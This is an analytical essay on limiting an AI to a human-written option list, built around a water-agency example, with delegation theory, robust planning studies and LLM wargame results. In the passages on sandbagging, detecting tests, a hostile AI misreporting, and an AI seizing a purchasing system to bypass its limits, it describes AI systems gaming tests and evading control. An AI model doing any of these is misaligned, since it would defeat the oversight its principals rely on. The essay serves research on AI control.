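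Episodic reward helps here too, because an AI that earns a separate reward for each choice has no reason to pick a site based on what that site will allow later. But people then have to judge an intake before it has a plant attached. They can do this reasonably well for decisions with standard engineering tests, such as the strength of a pipe, but less well for decisions whose effects depend on the rest of the design.

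The agency can let the AI choose the strategy and leave the remaining decisions to human engineers, who would make them as they do for any plan the board approves. The agency therefore does not have to refine the list until it settles every detail. The AI's influence then ends with its choice, as long as the engineers do not hand the design to another AI and tell it to minimise the cost.

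## Which options should be allowed when the AI's aims are uncertain?

The water agency may get better results by removing some acceptable strategies from its list. If the AI favours desalination more than the agency does, it may pick desalination even when recycling would be better. Leaving desalination off the list prevents this. Economists have studied the same problem since the 1970s, mostly for employees and regulated companies. A *principal* decides which actions to permit, called the *delegation set*, and an *agent*, who knows more, picks one.

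### A cap on a biased expert

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the basic model in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1980). The principal cannot see what the agent knows and cannot pay for good results, so it can control the agent only by limiting the agent's choices. If the permitted actions form a single range, the principal should give a wider range to an agent whose preferences are closer to its own. Economists call this the *ally principle*.

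Suppose the agency has decided to build a desalination plant and only the size is open. The right size, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 100 million gallons a day. The AI knows $\theta$ and the agency does not. The AI also prefers a plant that is too large by $b$, perhaps because its score gives too much weight to shortages. If the plant has size $a$, their losses are

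$$\text{agency: } (a-\theta)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{AI: } (a-\theta-b)^2$$

Let $b = 0.2$. An AI with complete freedom always builds a plant that is 0.2 too large, which gives the agency a loss of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If the agency ignores the AI and builds a plant of size 0.5, its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

A cap does better than either. With a cap of $\bar{a}$, the AI builds at the cap whenever $\theta$ is above $\bar{a} - b$. A plant at the cap could therefore mean that the right size is anything from $\bar{a} - b$ to 1. The best single size for that range is its midpoint, so the best cap satisfies

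$$\bar{a} = \frac{(\bar{a} - b) + 1}{2}, \quad \text{which gives} \quad \bar{a} = 1 - b$$

Here the best cap is 0.8. When the right size is below 0.6, the AI still builds a plant that is 0.2 too large. When the right size is above 0.6, it builds a plant of size 0.8, which is sometimes too large and sometimes too small but right on average. The agency's average loss falls to about 0.029.

The average loss with the best cap is $b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$, which reaches 1/12 when $b = 0.5$. The best cap is then 0.5, and the AI always builds at the cap because its preferred size is never smaller. Delegating the choice has no benefit in this case, because the agency could have chosen that size without the AI.

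A cap still permits infinitely many sizes, but a short list of sizes can do almost as well. The table gives the agency's average loss when the sizes on each list are spaced to minimize it.

| Sizes the AI may choose | No bias | $b = 0.2$ | $b = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| The best two sizes | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.075 |
| The best six sizes | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
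| Any size up to the best cap | 0 | 0.029 | 0.075 |
| Any size | 0 | 0.040 | 0.160 |

Extra options are worth most when the AI's aims are close to the agency's. If the AI has no bias, allowing six sizes instead of two removes about nine-tenths of the remaining loss, but if its bias is 0.4, the same change makes almost no difference. With a bias of 0.2, even a list of two sizes (0.29 and 0.71) is slightly better than complete freedom.

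### Good options that are worth leaving off

Strategies such as recycling and desalination do not lie on a scale, so the agency cannot simply set a cap. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010), the economists Mark Armstrong and John Vickers study a principal who can check the project an agent proposes but cannot see which other projects were available.

Their interest in the problem began with company mergers. Suppose a regulator wants the largest total gain for companies and consumers together. A company could propose merger A, which would raise its profits by 10 and cost consumers 4, or merger B, which would raise its profits by 5 and benefit consumers by 4. If the regulator permits every merger with a positive total, the company proposes A, for a total gain of 6. If the regulator permits only mergers that do not hurt consumers, the company proposes B, for a total gain of 9. But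 when A is the only merger available, the stricter rule blocks it, and the gain of 6 is lost. With these numbers, the stricter rule is better if B is available in more than two-thirds of the cases where A is.

Armstrong and Vickers prove that the principal should forbid some good projects whenever the agent sometimes has more than one to choose from. The principal loses almost nothing by forbidding a project that is barely worthwhile, and the agent may then choose another permitted project, which will usually be worth more. The rule should be strictest for projects that benefit the agent most, because the agent can end up choosing them over the widest range of alternatives. Under fairly mild conditions, the principal should also permit a smaller share of projects when the agent has more to choose from.

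An AI that can generate a billion plans would therefore need a much stricter rule than a company with two possible mergers. However, the theory assumes that the principal can verify a proposed project's quality. People may be unable to do this for a plan that exploits a fault in how they score plans.

*Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) uses a model that is closer to the option list. Each option $i$ has a value $v_i$ that only the agent can see, and a fixed bias $b_i$ that the principal also knows. The principal writes a list, and the agent picks the option on it with the highest $v_i + b_i$. The principal receives only $v_i$.

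For example, suppose recycling, underground storage and desalination each have an independent 50% chance of being worth 4 to the agency and are otherwise worth nothing. The AI's biases towards them are 0, 1 and 6. If all three are on the list, the AI always picks desalination, even when it knows desalination is worthless, because that still gives it 6 and nothing else can give it more than 5. The agency then earns 2 on average, the same as if it had chosen a strategy at random. Without desalination on the list, the AI picks a valuable strategy whenever recycling or storage is valuable, so the agency earns 3 on average.

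A simple way to write such a list is to remove every option whose bias exceeds a set threshold. For six strategies, the agency would compare at most six lists instead of all 63. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that, if the values are independent, the best threshold list yields at least a third of the value of the best possible list. They also give an example in which it yields barely more than a third.

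Even the best possible list may be poor. In another of their examples, there are $n$ options, each worth almost 1 with probability $1/n$ and otherwise nothing, and the AI's biases towards them are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to $n$. The biases differ by more than any option is worth, so the AI always picks the listed option with the largest bias. Every list, however long, therefore earns about $1/n$ on average. With ten options that is 0.10, whereas someone who knew the values and had no bias would earn about $1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$.

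The one-third guarantee probably does not apply to the water agency, because the values of its strategies are not independent. A dry decade affects the dam, underground storage and recycling together. When values are correlated, threshold lists can do much worse. Unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, no fast method can always find even a nearly best list. With only six strategies, though, the agency could check every list.

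### Actions that nobody can forbid

An *outside option* is an action the agent can take without the principal's permission. For example, an employee can resign, and a shopper can buy from another shop.

A shorter list makes bypassing the list more tempting to the AI. Suppose the AI in the example with three strategies can sometimes do this by taking control of the agency's purchasing system, which would be worth nothing to the agency and 5.5 to the AI. If it can, the list of recycling and storage earns the agency nothing, because those strategies never give the AI more than 5. The list with desalination still earns the agency 2, because desalination always gives the AI at least 6. If there is a 50% chance that the AI can bypass the list, the shorter list earns the agency 1.5 on average and the longer one earns 2, so the longer list is now better.

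Khodabakhsh and colleagues show that the one-third guarantee still holds if the outside option has a fixed value that the principal knows, but fails if that value is uncertain. In one family of examples, the best list yields at least 0.63, while the best threshold list yields only about $2/n$, or 0.02 when $n$ is 100. These examples are extreme because some options have values as large as $n^{n-1}$. Khodabakhsh and colleagues prove that threshold lists do very badly only when the best list depends on enormous, very unlikely values.

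For advanced AI, the greater concern is the outside option itself, which is what the AI could do by evading the limits. Most delegation models assume that the principal can enforce those limits, but this is doubtful for an AI that could find a flaw in its software or persuade an engineer to help it. The Claude models that entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests were able to because of a connection that the developer did not know existed. An agency that is unaware of such a connection cannot estimate the value of the outside option, so it needs to secure its systems before it relies on a strict list.

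### When nobody knows the bias

The best cap on the size of the plant depends on the AI's bias, $b$, which the agency may guess wrong. If the agency sets the cap at 0.8 because it believes the bias is 0.2, but the bias is really 0.4, its average loss is 0.088, which is worse than if it ignored the AI and built a plant of size 0.5. If it makes the opposite mistake and sets the cap at 0.6 when the bias is only 0.2, its average loss is 0.040, which is still much better than having no AI.

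People may underestimate the chance that an AI's aims differ from their own. The experiment in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found evidence that people project human tendencies and their own preferences onto AI. People who expect an AI to choose as they would will give it too much freedom if its aims are different.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, work out the best cap when the principal knows only how likely each bias is. If the average bias is $\bar{b}$ and its variance is $\sigma^2$, and no possible bias is too large, the best cap is

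$$\bar{a} = 1 - \sqrt{\bar{b}^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose the AI is equally likely to have no bias or a bias of 0.4. The average bias is still 0.2, but the best cap falls from 0.80 to about 0.72 because the agency has to guard against the larger bias. The agency's average loss is then about 0.044. If it could find out which kind of AI it had and set the cap accordingly, its average loss would be about 0.037. The model can therefore be used to measure the value of research that reveals an AI's aims, and Bergemann and colleagues show that reducing the average bias makes such research more valuable.

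The agency could try to learn the AI's bias by offering it a choice between two lists. *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) shows how this could work. One list has only moderate sizes, and the other has small and large plants with nothing in between. An AI with little bias picks the second list because it sometimes prefers a small plant. A more biased AI rarely does, so it picks the first. But the gap in the second list leads to larger errors, so the method would be worthwhile only if the agency did not mind large errors very much. With squared losses, as in this example, a single cap is best.

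The agency could also let the AI recommend any size and then subtract 0.2, but an AI that expects this will add 0.2 to its recommendation. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) proves more generally that if a restriction actually changes what an AI does, the principal must lose either honest reports or its best outcome. A hard cap can avoid the dishonesty, but it rules out some plants that the agency would want.

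These calculations assume that people know the direction of the bias. If the AI might prefer plants that are too small, the agency also needs a minimum size. Laussel and Long (2019) similarly argue that constitutions should give politicians both a floor and a cap when voters do not know the politicians' preferences. They also prove that the permitted range should widen as the state of the world becomes more uncertain. By that reasoning, an agency with a less predictable climate needs a more varied list.

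### When testing the AI first helps

AI companies usually test an AI's abilities before deciding what it may do. Bergemann and colleagues ask whether tests can help when the AI may *sandbag* (do badly on purpose). In their model, an AI can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks.

Whether tests help depends on how bias changes with capability. Suppose a weaker AI can design plants up to size 0.8 and has a bias of 0.4, while a stronger AI can design any plant and has a bias of 0.1. The agency wants to cap the weaker one at 0.6 and the stronger one at 0.9. It can do this by giving the higher cap to any AI that passes a test too hard for the weaker one. The higher cap gives the stronger AI a reason to pass.

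If the biases are reversed, the agency would ideally give the stronger AI a cap of 0.6 and let the weaker one build up to its limit of 0.8. But the stronger AI could fail the test on purpose to get the cap of 0.8. Any rule that gives a higher cap for a lower score has this problem, so testing doesn't help, and the agency can do no better than a single cap for both, at about 0.71 if the two are equally likely.

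Nobody has established which case applies to advanced AI. More capable systems might come closer to human values, or they might pursue their own aims more effectively. Bergemann and colleagues also consider the case where AI systems of middling ability are the most biased. In that case, the principal should give middling systems a common cap and relax it only for those that pass the hardest tests.

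*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a more hopeful result from a 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues. If an AI cannot tell whether a task is real or a test, and cannot remember earlier tasks perfectly, then with enough tests the principal can do as well as with a fully aligned AI. A misaligned AI either reveals its misalignment during the tests or behaves well to avoid detection. The result depends on the AI being unable to recognise a test, but Bergemann and colleagues cite 2025 research in which leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance.

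### Which decisions to hand over

An AI with different aims can still be worth using for some decisions. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) weigh the agent's knowledge against the difference in aims. In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob knows one number that is not in the box. If he shared her aims and chose for her, she would earn about 2.33 on average. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal probability. If he chose for her with these aims, she would earn about 1.92, so she should decide for herself. Bob would be worth using if his aims were a little closer to hers or his information a little better.

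Herrmann and colleagues prove that handing over every possible decision requires almost perfect agreement. For Alice to hand every decision to Bob, she would have to agree with his ranking of all the available actions if she learned exactly what he believed and wanted. Handing over one kind of decision requires much less agreement, because Alice and Bob's differences may not matter for that kind. An option list takes advantage of this, since the AI and the agency only have to agree well enough about six strategies.

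The third factor in their analysis is *reach*, meaning the actions available to the agent. Greater reach may bring better opportunities or worse dangers. A list lets the agency set the AI's reach, but the agency gives up any better strategy the AI might have thought of.

Delegation models usually assume that the set of possible actions is known, which is doubtful for advanced AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that enforced limits on an AI's actions give strong guarantees, but people working in open-ended settings struggle to anticipate every kind of unsafe action. A list of options avoids this problem only if the AI chooses the strategy without also carrying it out, and no combination of permitted options is dangerous.

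### Shortening the list as distrust grows

The most cautious models allow for an AI that wants to do harm. Fudenberg and Liang consider a risky medical treatment that is worth 1 to a patient who needs it and −1 to one who does not. A designer chooses which facts about the patients to give an AI, and the AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. The designer then treats the groups that appear to need treatment.

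Checking the AI's report against known totals is not enough. Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and a blood test picks out exactly those patients. A hostile AI could report that none of them need it and that two-thirds of the other 60% do. This matches the known total, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer would then treat the 60% and leave out everyone who needed treatment.

The designer can limit the damage by giving the AI only facts that single out a small share of patients. If 25% need treatment and the AI can distinguish only 1% from the rest, it can cause at most 1% to receive treatment wrongly, but a helpful AI can also help at most 1%. When 40% need treatment, the best policy is to give the AI full information if the chance that it is hostile is below a third, let it influence only about 20% of patients if the chance is between a third and a half, and ignore it if the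 chance is higher.

The water agency can apply similar reasoning to its four original strategies. Suppose that the five futures in its cost table are equally likely and that the AI knows which one will occur. A helpful AI picks the cheapest listed strategy for that future, and a hostile one picks the most expensive. If $\alpha$ is the chance that the AI is hostile, an option belongs on the list only if

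$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{saving with a helpful AI} \;>\; \alpha \times \text{extra cost with a hostile AI}$$

The table shows the best list for each level of distrust, with average costs in billions of dollars.

| Chance that the AI is hostile | Best list | Cost with a helpful AI | Cost with a hostile AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | All four strategies | 2.42 | 4.18 |
| 6% to 27% | Dam, recycling, cutting demand | 2.46 | 3.52 |
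| 27% to 47% | Recycling, cutting demand | 2.54 | 3.30 |
| Above 47% | Recycling | 2.90 | 2.90 |

The agency would remove desalination first. Desalination is the cheapest strategy only in the much drier future, so having it available would let a helpful AI save just $0.04 billion on average. A hostile AI would pick it in three of the five futures, at an extra cost of $0.66 billion on average. Cutting demand would be the last strategy the agency removes, because a helpful AI would save much more with it. That would leave only recycling, so the agency would no longer need the AI to choose.

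These percentages depend on the made-up costs, and few people could say whether the chance of hostility is 5% or 10%. But the agency can see without a precise figure that desalination adds little benefit if the AI is helpful and a lot of risk if it is not. An AI that is only biased would do less damage than one that always picks the worst strategy, so the agency could give it a longer list.

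## What is lost when the AI may not add options?

An AI that has to choose from the water agency's list can do no better than the best of the six strategies on it. If someone could have thought of a seventh that was cheaper and safer, the agency misses out on the savings and the added safety. Some analysts who plan under deep uncertainty consider this loss so serious that they no longer rely on people to write the candidate strategies.

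### Letting a computer write the candidates

*How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) applied several planning methods to the water supply of North Carolina's Research Triangle. The methods selected substantially different plans. One of the paper's recommendations was that alternatives "should be searched rather than prespecified".

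Reed and Herman (2016) argue in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* that prewritten lists of alternatives tend to stay close to what planners already do, hide trade-offs between goals, and may contain no plan that meets people's needs. Four utilities in the Research Triangle wanted enough water in their reservoirs in more than 99% of years, restrictions on customers in fewer than 20% of years, and a limit on financial losses in the worst cases. Restrictions alone, the usual response to drought, could not meet all of these standards. The utilities also needed to transfer water among themselves and use savings or insurance.

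Search was only partly responsible for this improvement. People came up with transfers and insurance, and an algorithm chose four numbers for each of four utilities: the risk of running short at which it restricts use, the risk at which it asks for a transfer, how much revenue it saves, and how much it spends on insurance. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be $10^{16}$ plans. An option list would lose most of this fine tuning, but it could include transfers and insurance as soon as one engineer thought of them.

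This approach is called *many-objective robust decision making* (MORDM). Its developers wanted to help with problems that have several conflicting goals, for which people struggle to list promising options (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020, *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*). Singh, Reed and Keller (2015) describe the steps in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*. People first name their objectives and the levers they control. An evolutionary algorithm then simulates plans and breeds new ones from the best, much as AlphaEvolve does with programs.

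The algorithm does not need a single score to decide which plans are better. Plan $a$ *dominates* plan $b$ if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If $f_1, \dots, f_m$ are the objectives and lower values are better, this means

$$f_i(a) \leq f_i(b) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad f_j(a) < f_j(b) \text{ for at least one } j$$

The algorithm discards dominated plans. The remaining plans form a *Pareto set*, in which improving on one objective always means giving up something on another. People study these trade-offs, set the minimum performance they would accept, test the plans against many possible futures and choose one. This reverses the roles in an option list, where people write the options and the AI chooses.

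Using several objectives does not prevent over-optimisation. No other plan can dominate the one with the fewest shortage days, because none beats it on that objective. The plan that makes water ruinously hard to order would therefore stay in the Pareto set, even if the agency added farm welfare as an objective. With that objective added, though, people could see how badly the plan harmed farms and reject it.

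### Searched plans against listed plans

Two British case studies compared plans found by a search with plans chosen from a list. They assessed the listed plans with *info-gap analysis*, a method devised by Yakov Ben-Haim. It tests each plan against the most likely future, then against increasingly unlikely ones. The further a plan gets before it fails, the more robust it is. For the search, they used robust optimisation, in which an evolutionary algorithm looked for plans that were cheap and succeeded in a large share of all the futures.

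In *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016) planned fifty years of water supply for part of Sussex, in southern England, across 288 futures. Plans found by search were cheaper at every level of robustness than plans chosen from a list. However, a computer had generated the list's 28,000 plans at random from at least ten million possible combinations of measures and construction dates, so the list was very different from six strategies written by engineers.

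The missing plans also mattered less than the researchers had expected. The search found several good plans not on the list, but the researchers attributed the difference between the info-gap plans and the searched plans mainly to how info-gap analysis tests robustness. One difficult future can stop the analysis from testing more distant futures, even if the plan would have succeeded in many of them. The info-gap plans therefore often started with a large reservoir, for £47.8 million. The searched plans usually started with a £36.7 million scheme to reuse wastewater and added smaller sources later.

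The local water company's plan is closer to a human-written option. It included the wastewater scheme, underground storage, a pipeline to refill a reservoir and a new river intake. The searched plans often used the same measures but added more water sooner. The company's planners had therefore found many of the right measures without a search, though not the right timing.

Roach, Kapelan and Ledbetter (2015), in *Comparison of info-gap and robust optimisation methods for integrated water resource management*, found a clearer disadvantage of using a list. They compared plans for Bristol that combined 31 possible measures, across 1,986 futures. Plans found by search were cheaper than those from the list at most levels of robustness, and the gap widened at around 90% because the list lacked a group of good combinations. Above 95%, plans from the two methods cost about the same. Bristol Water's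 own plan succeeded in only 54% of the futures and was considerably less cost-effective than the plans from either method, but the company had planned for 25 years instead of 50, and for a narrower range of futures.

Neither study isolates the effect of a short list written by people, because the two methods also measured robustness differently. The search had another advantage, since the researchers compared the plans in the same 288 futures that the search had used to find its own. Plans found this way will probably look better in those futures than in others.

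### Tuning a plan to the wrong lake

Bartholomew and Kwakkel tested how searched plans do in futures that the search had not used. They used the *lake problem*, a standard test case in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake. Polluting earns the town money, but too much of it ruins the lake. If $X_t$ is the concentration of pollution in year $t$, $a_t$ is what the town adds and $Y_t$ is what flows in naturally, then

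$$X_{t+1} = X_t + a_t + Y_t + \frac{X_t^q}{1+X_t^q} - bX_t$$

The last term is the pollution that the lake loses each year, and the fraction before it is the pollution that returns from the sediment. If more returns than leaves, the lake gets dirtier even after the town stops polluting.

The value of $b$ is unknown and could be anything from 0.1 to 0.45. The simplest search used $b = 0.42$, at which the lake cleans itself quickly, and $q = 2$. A concentration of 0.4 is then safe, because the lake removes 0.168 of pollution a year and the sediment returns only 0.138. But if $b$ is really 0.2, the lake removes only 0.08 a year, and the concentration keeps rising until it reaches almost 5. A plan that looks excellent under the assumed values can therefore destroy the lake under other values.

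Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared three kinds of search. In the first, they looked for the best plans in one assumed future. In the second, they repeated this for four more futures, chosen because the first plans did badly in them. In the third, they looked directly for plans that succeeded in as many as possible of 50 futures. They then tested all the plans in 10,000 futures and kept those that no other plan dominated on robustness. The table gives the results for fixed plans, which set the town's pollution for every year in advance.

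| Search | Model runs in one search | Plans found | Plans left after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assumed future | 500,000 | 90 | 1 |
| Five futures, one at a time | 2.5 million | 291 | 25 |
| 50 futures together | 15 million | 7 | 7 |

Of the 90 plans that were best in the assumed future, 89 were no longer among the best once the future was uncertain. For each of the 89, some other plan was at least as robust on every objective and more robust on one, but this does not mean that all 89 failed. In *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, Eker and Kwakkel (2018) similarly found that searching in several carefully chosen futures produced more robust plans than searching in one.

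Searching directly for robust plans takes a lot of computing time. The lake model is only one equation, but a realistic simulator might take a minute per run, and 15 million runs would then take more than 28 years on a single computer. The robust plans also performed much worse than the first search's plans in the future that the first search had assumed.

Even this search could go wrong. In another version of the problem, the town could change its pollution level only once every ten years. The plans found by searching across 50 futures then earned more money than those from the five-future search, but were more likely to ruin the lake in the larger test. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think the 50 sampled futures probably happened to favour aggressive plans, so the search selected them.

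These results weaken the case for search, but they don't show that people would do better, because nobody in the study wrote a plan by hand. An engineer who knows little about $b$ might propose releasing a small amount of pollution and checking the lake every year. Such a plan would probably be far from the best in any one future, but it wouldn't be tuned to a particular value of $b$. Bartholomew and Kwakkel also found that plans with rules for responding to the state of the lake were more robust, whichever search produced them. People had decided to allow such rules before any search began.

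### How many options people miss

People overlook many of the options they know enough to think of. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, studied decisions that mattered personally to the people making them. When the full set of options was not obvious, people identified less than half of the ones they might have wanted. The options they overlooked were, on average, as good as the ones they listed.

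If a list contains half of the good options and the other half are just as good, the best option is missing about half the time. But the average loss is modest, because the best option on the list is usually nearly as good. In the earlier example where true value and error vary equally, the top-scoring of six options had an average true value of 0.90 standard deviations. This would rise to 1.15 with twelve options and to 3.44 with a million, provided none of the million exploited a serious fault in the score. Most of the loss therefore comes from excluding plans people would never have written, rather than the few they forgot.

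Simple methods can help people remember more. In Siebert and Keeney's other four studies, people came up with more and better options when they used their objectives as prompts. For example, the water agency's engineers could ask what would keep rivers healthy, then separately ask what would keep bills low.

People overlook some of their objectives as well. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, found that people consider too narrow a range of objectives and don't think hard enough about the range they do consider. Giving people the names of categories helped, as did challenging them to do better and warning them that important objectives were missing. Better objectives would improve both the list and the AI's score, so they would also help with open search.

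Organisations often consider only one option. In *Surprising but true*, Nutt (1999) followed 356 decisions in medium and large organisations in the United States and Canada. Managers developed several options in fewer than a fifth of them. Decisions with several options succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. One air-conditioning company spent eight years on another firm's idea for a solar heat pump and gave up only after energy prices fell, without ever looking for a different way to heat homes efficiently.

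Nutt mostly counted a decision as successful if the organisation was still using it two years later, which doesn't show that it was the best option. Managers with more time or support may also have been more likely both to consider several options and to succeed, so the extra options may not explain the whole difference.

His figures also suggest that considering more options helps more reliably than inventing new ones. Of the 44 custom solutions managers designed, 53% were still in full use after two years, compared with 78% of the 21 solutions that combined the best practices of several other organisations. All nine solutions from repeated searches of what vendors and consultants offered were still in full use, though nine is a small sample. People can add borrowed ideas like these to an option list without any help from an AI.

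### What AI has added in 2026

Losing an option that people forgot to list matters much less than losing one that nobody could have written. A recent example comes from mathematics. Polynomial maps turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture held that such a map is reversible if its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions on July 20. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the map.

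Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) shows how easy the counterexample is to verify. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Finding the map was much harder. About 1,300 coefficients in the determinant had to cancel, and Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found such a map. Mathematicians have since worked out a geometric explanation.

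An option list would have been useless here, because any mathematician who could have put the right map on it could already have disproved the conjecture.

With an option list, the AI's job is to choose among ideas that people have written. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a similar job, in which they could only judge which of two written proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, about nine pairs more than expected from guessing. The paper's estimate for a human expert is 77%. Training may narrow that gap. *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) argues that models can learn to judge research ideas from journals' past decisions.

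Together, these two results suggest a drawback of option lists. Restricting an AI to a list leaves it the job that Baig and colleagues tested, which people still did better, and rules out the kind of work in which AI has done things that people had not. The comparison is loose because the test measured agreement with researchers, and an AI that disagreed with them might occasionally have been the better judge.

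The counterexample also comes from a field where it is unusually safe to let an AI search beyond the options people have written. An exact check separates a real counterexample from a fake one within minutes, so the AI can propose almost anything without doing harm. People have the least need to restrict an AI to a list of options when its proposals are this easy to verify.

### Would unrestricted systems win anyway?

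Even if a list is safer, competition may push people to abandon it. The writer Gwern Branwen made an early version of this argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A *tool AI* only provides information or advice, while an *agent AI* acts on its own. Branwen argued that agents would be worth more economically, because having people approve each step slows a system down. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because they can learn to choose what to compute, which data to collect and which experiments to run.

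An option list avoids part of the first problem, because the AI's choice can take effect without anyone approving it. But people still have to write the options. A trading firm that had people write a new list before every order would lose to a firm whose AI wrote its own orders in a fraction of a second. A chip designer that let its AI choose among only six layouts would probably lose to one that searched millions and tested the best.

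The second problem is less serious for a list, because a list restricts only the AI's final choice, not the thinking behind it. The water agency's AI could still decide which simulations to run and how to divide its computing time. It could not drill test wells or change prices to see how customers react, because those are actions in the world. If such experiments would help, people would have to put them on a separate list.

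One reply is that some decisions gain little from new options. The possible gain is easy to compare with the risk. Suppose open search would usually find a plan that is better than the best listed one by $G$, but with probability $p$ it picks a plan that is worse by $D$. Open search is better on average only if

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,D, \quad \text{or} \quad p < \frac{G}{G+D}$$

If a new plan would save the water agency $0.3 billion and a ruined groundwater basin would cost it an extra $30 billion, open search is worthwhile only if the chance of ruin is below about 1%. The possible saving is also limited, because raising the dam costs $2.0 billion in the expected future and even a free plan could save only that much there. For a company looking for a new antibiotic, $G$ could be enormous, and $D$ is fairly small as long as the company tests every candidate before anyone takes it.

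A water agency also has little reason to fear competition. Its customers cannot easily switch to a neighbouring agency whose AI is less restricted, so it can miss a slightly cheaper plan without much harm. A company with direct rivals may go out of business if it limits its AI to a list while they let theirs search freely, even if the list was sensible.

Branwen's argument is about which systems people will adopt, which may not be the ones that make the best decisions. Companies tend to lose business to competitors over mistakes that show up quickly, but when mistakes take twenty years to appear, the plans with the best scores win contracts long before anyone discovers which scores were wrong. In that case, one careful company can do little by restricting its own AI, and a list of human-written options would probably last only if a regulator required everyone to use one.

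Decisions are hardest when a new option could be very valuable but a mistake would take a long time to notice. An AI might design a microbe that cleans a polluted aquifer far more cheaply than anything engineers have proposed. An agency could test the microbe in a laboratory and in a few isolated wells, but could not remove it from the aquifer if it discovered ten years later that the microbe was producing a toxin.

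## How do AI systems behave when they must choose from a fixed list?

Researchers often make language models choose from options that people have written, partly because fixed options make the answers easy to count. Few of these experiments were designed to test option lists as a safety measure. But several lists included options as drastic as a nuclear strike, so the results are some evidence of what happens when a list contains an option it shouldn't.

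### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated crises among eight invented nations, with the same language model playing all eight. On each of 14 days, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

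GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 took no nuclear actions, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat took them 0.1% to 0.2% of the time. Even a rate that low adds up over many actions. In the scenario that began peacefully, GPT-3.5 took nearly 600 actions per simulation, and about 1.2 of them were nuclear. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear actions from the same list about 7% of the time.

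Instructions also reduced escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with a small model, Mistral 7B. When they asked it to write privately about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and it took no nuclear actions. They did not measure whether the nations still achieved their goals.

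*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Each model played 80 simulated games, with the same 21 possible actions as the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let an AI weapon do the targeting. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described the simulated players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

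In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Payne reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

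The 95% figure is less informative than it looks. Payne counts a game if either side reaches a certain level on the list, and six of the 30 options are at or above that level, including two that only threaten a strategic strike. An average game had about 16 turns, or 31 choices between the two players. If both had picked at random, the chance that at least one choice reached that level would have been

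$$1 - \left(\tfrac{24}{30}\right)^{31} \approx 99.9\%$$

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action usually gained territory, so conceding usually meant losing it, and a side that gained enough territory won. Some scenarios also encouraged escalation, and one included the warning that "the side that hesitates faces total annihilation". Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and a rule simulating accidents escalated it.

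The list did not force these outcomes. In one scenario without a deadline, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In scenarios with a deadline, GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold in every game. Those scenarios also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Payne's earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), tested models on decisions about trade, borders and other international disputes. The models chose "ESCALATE" only once in more than 700 valid decisions.

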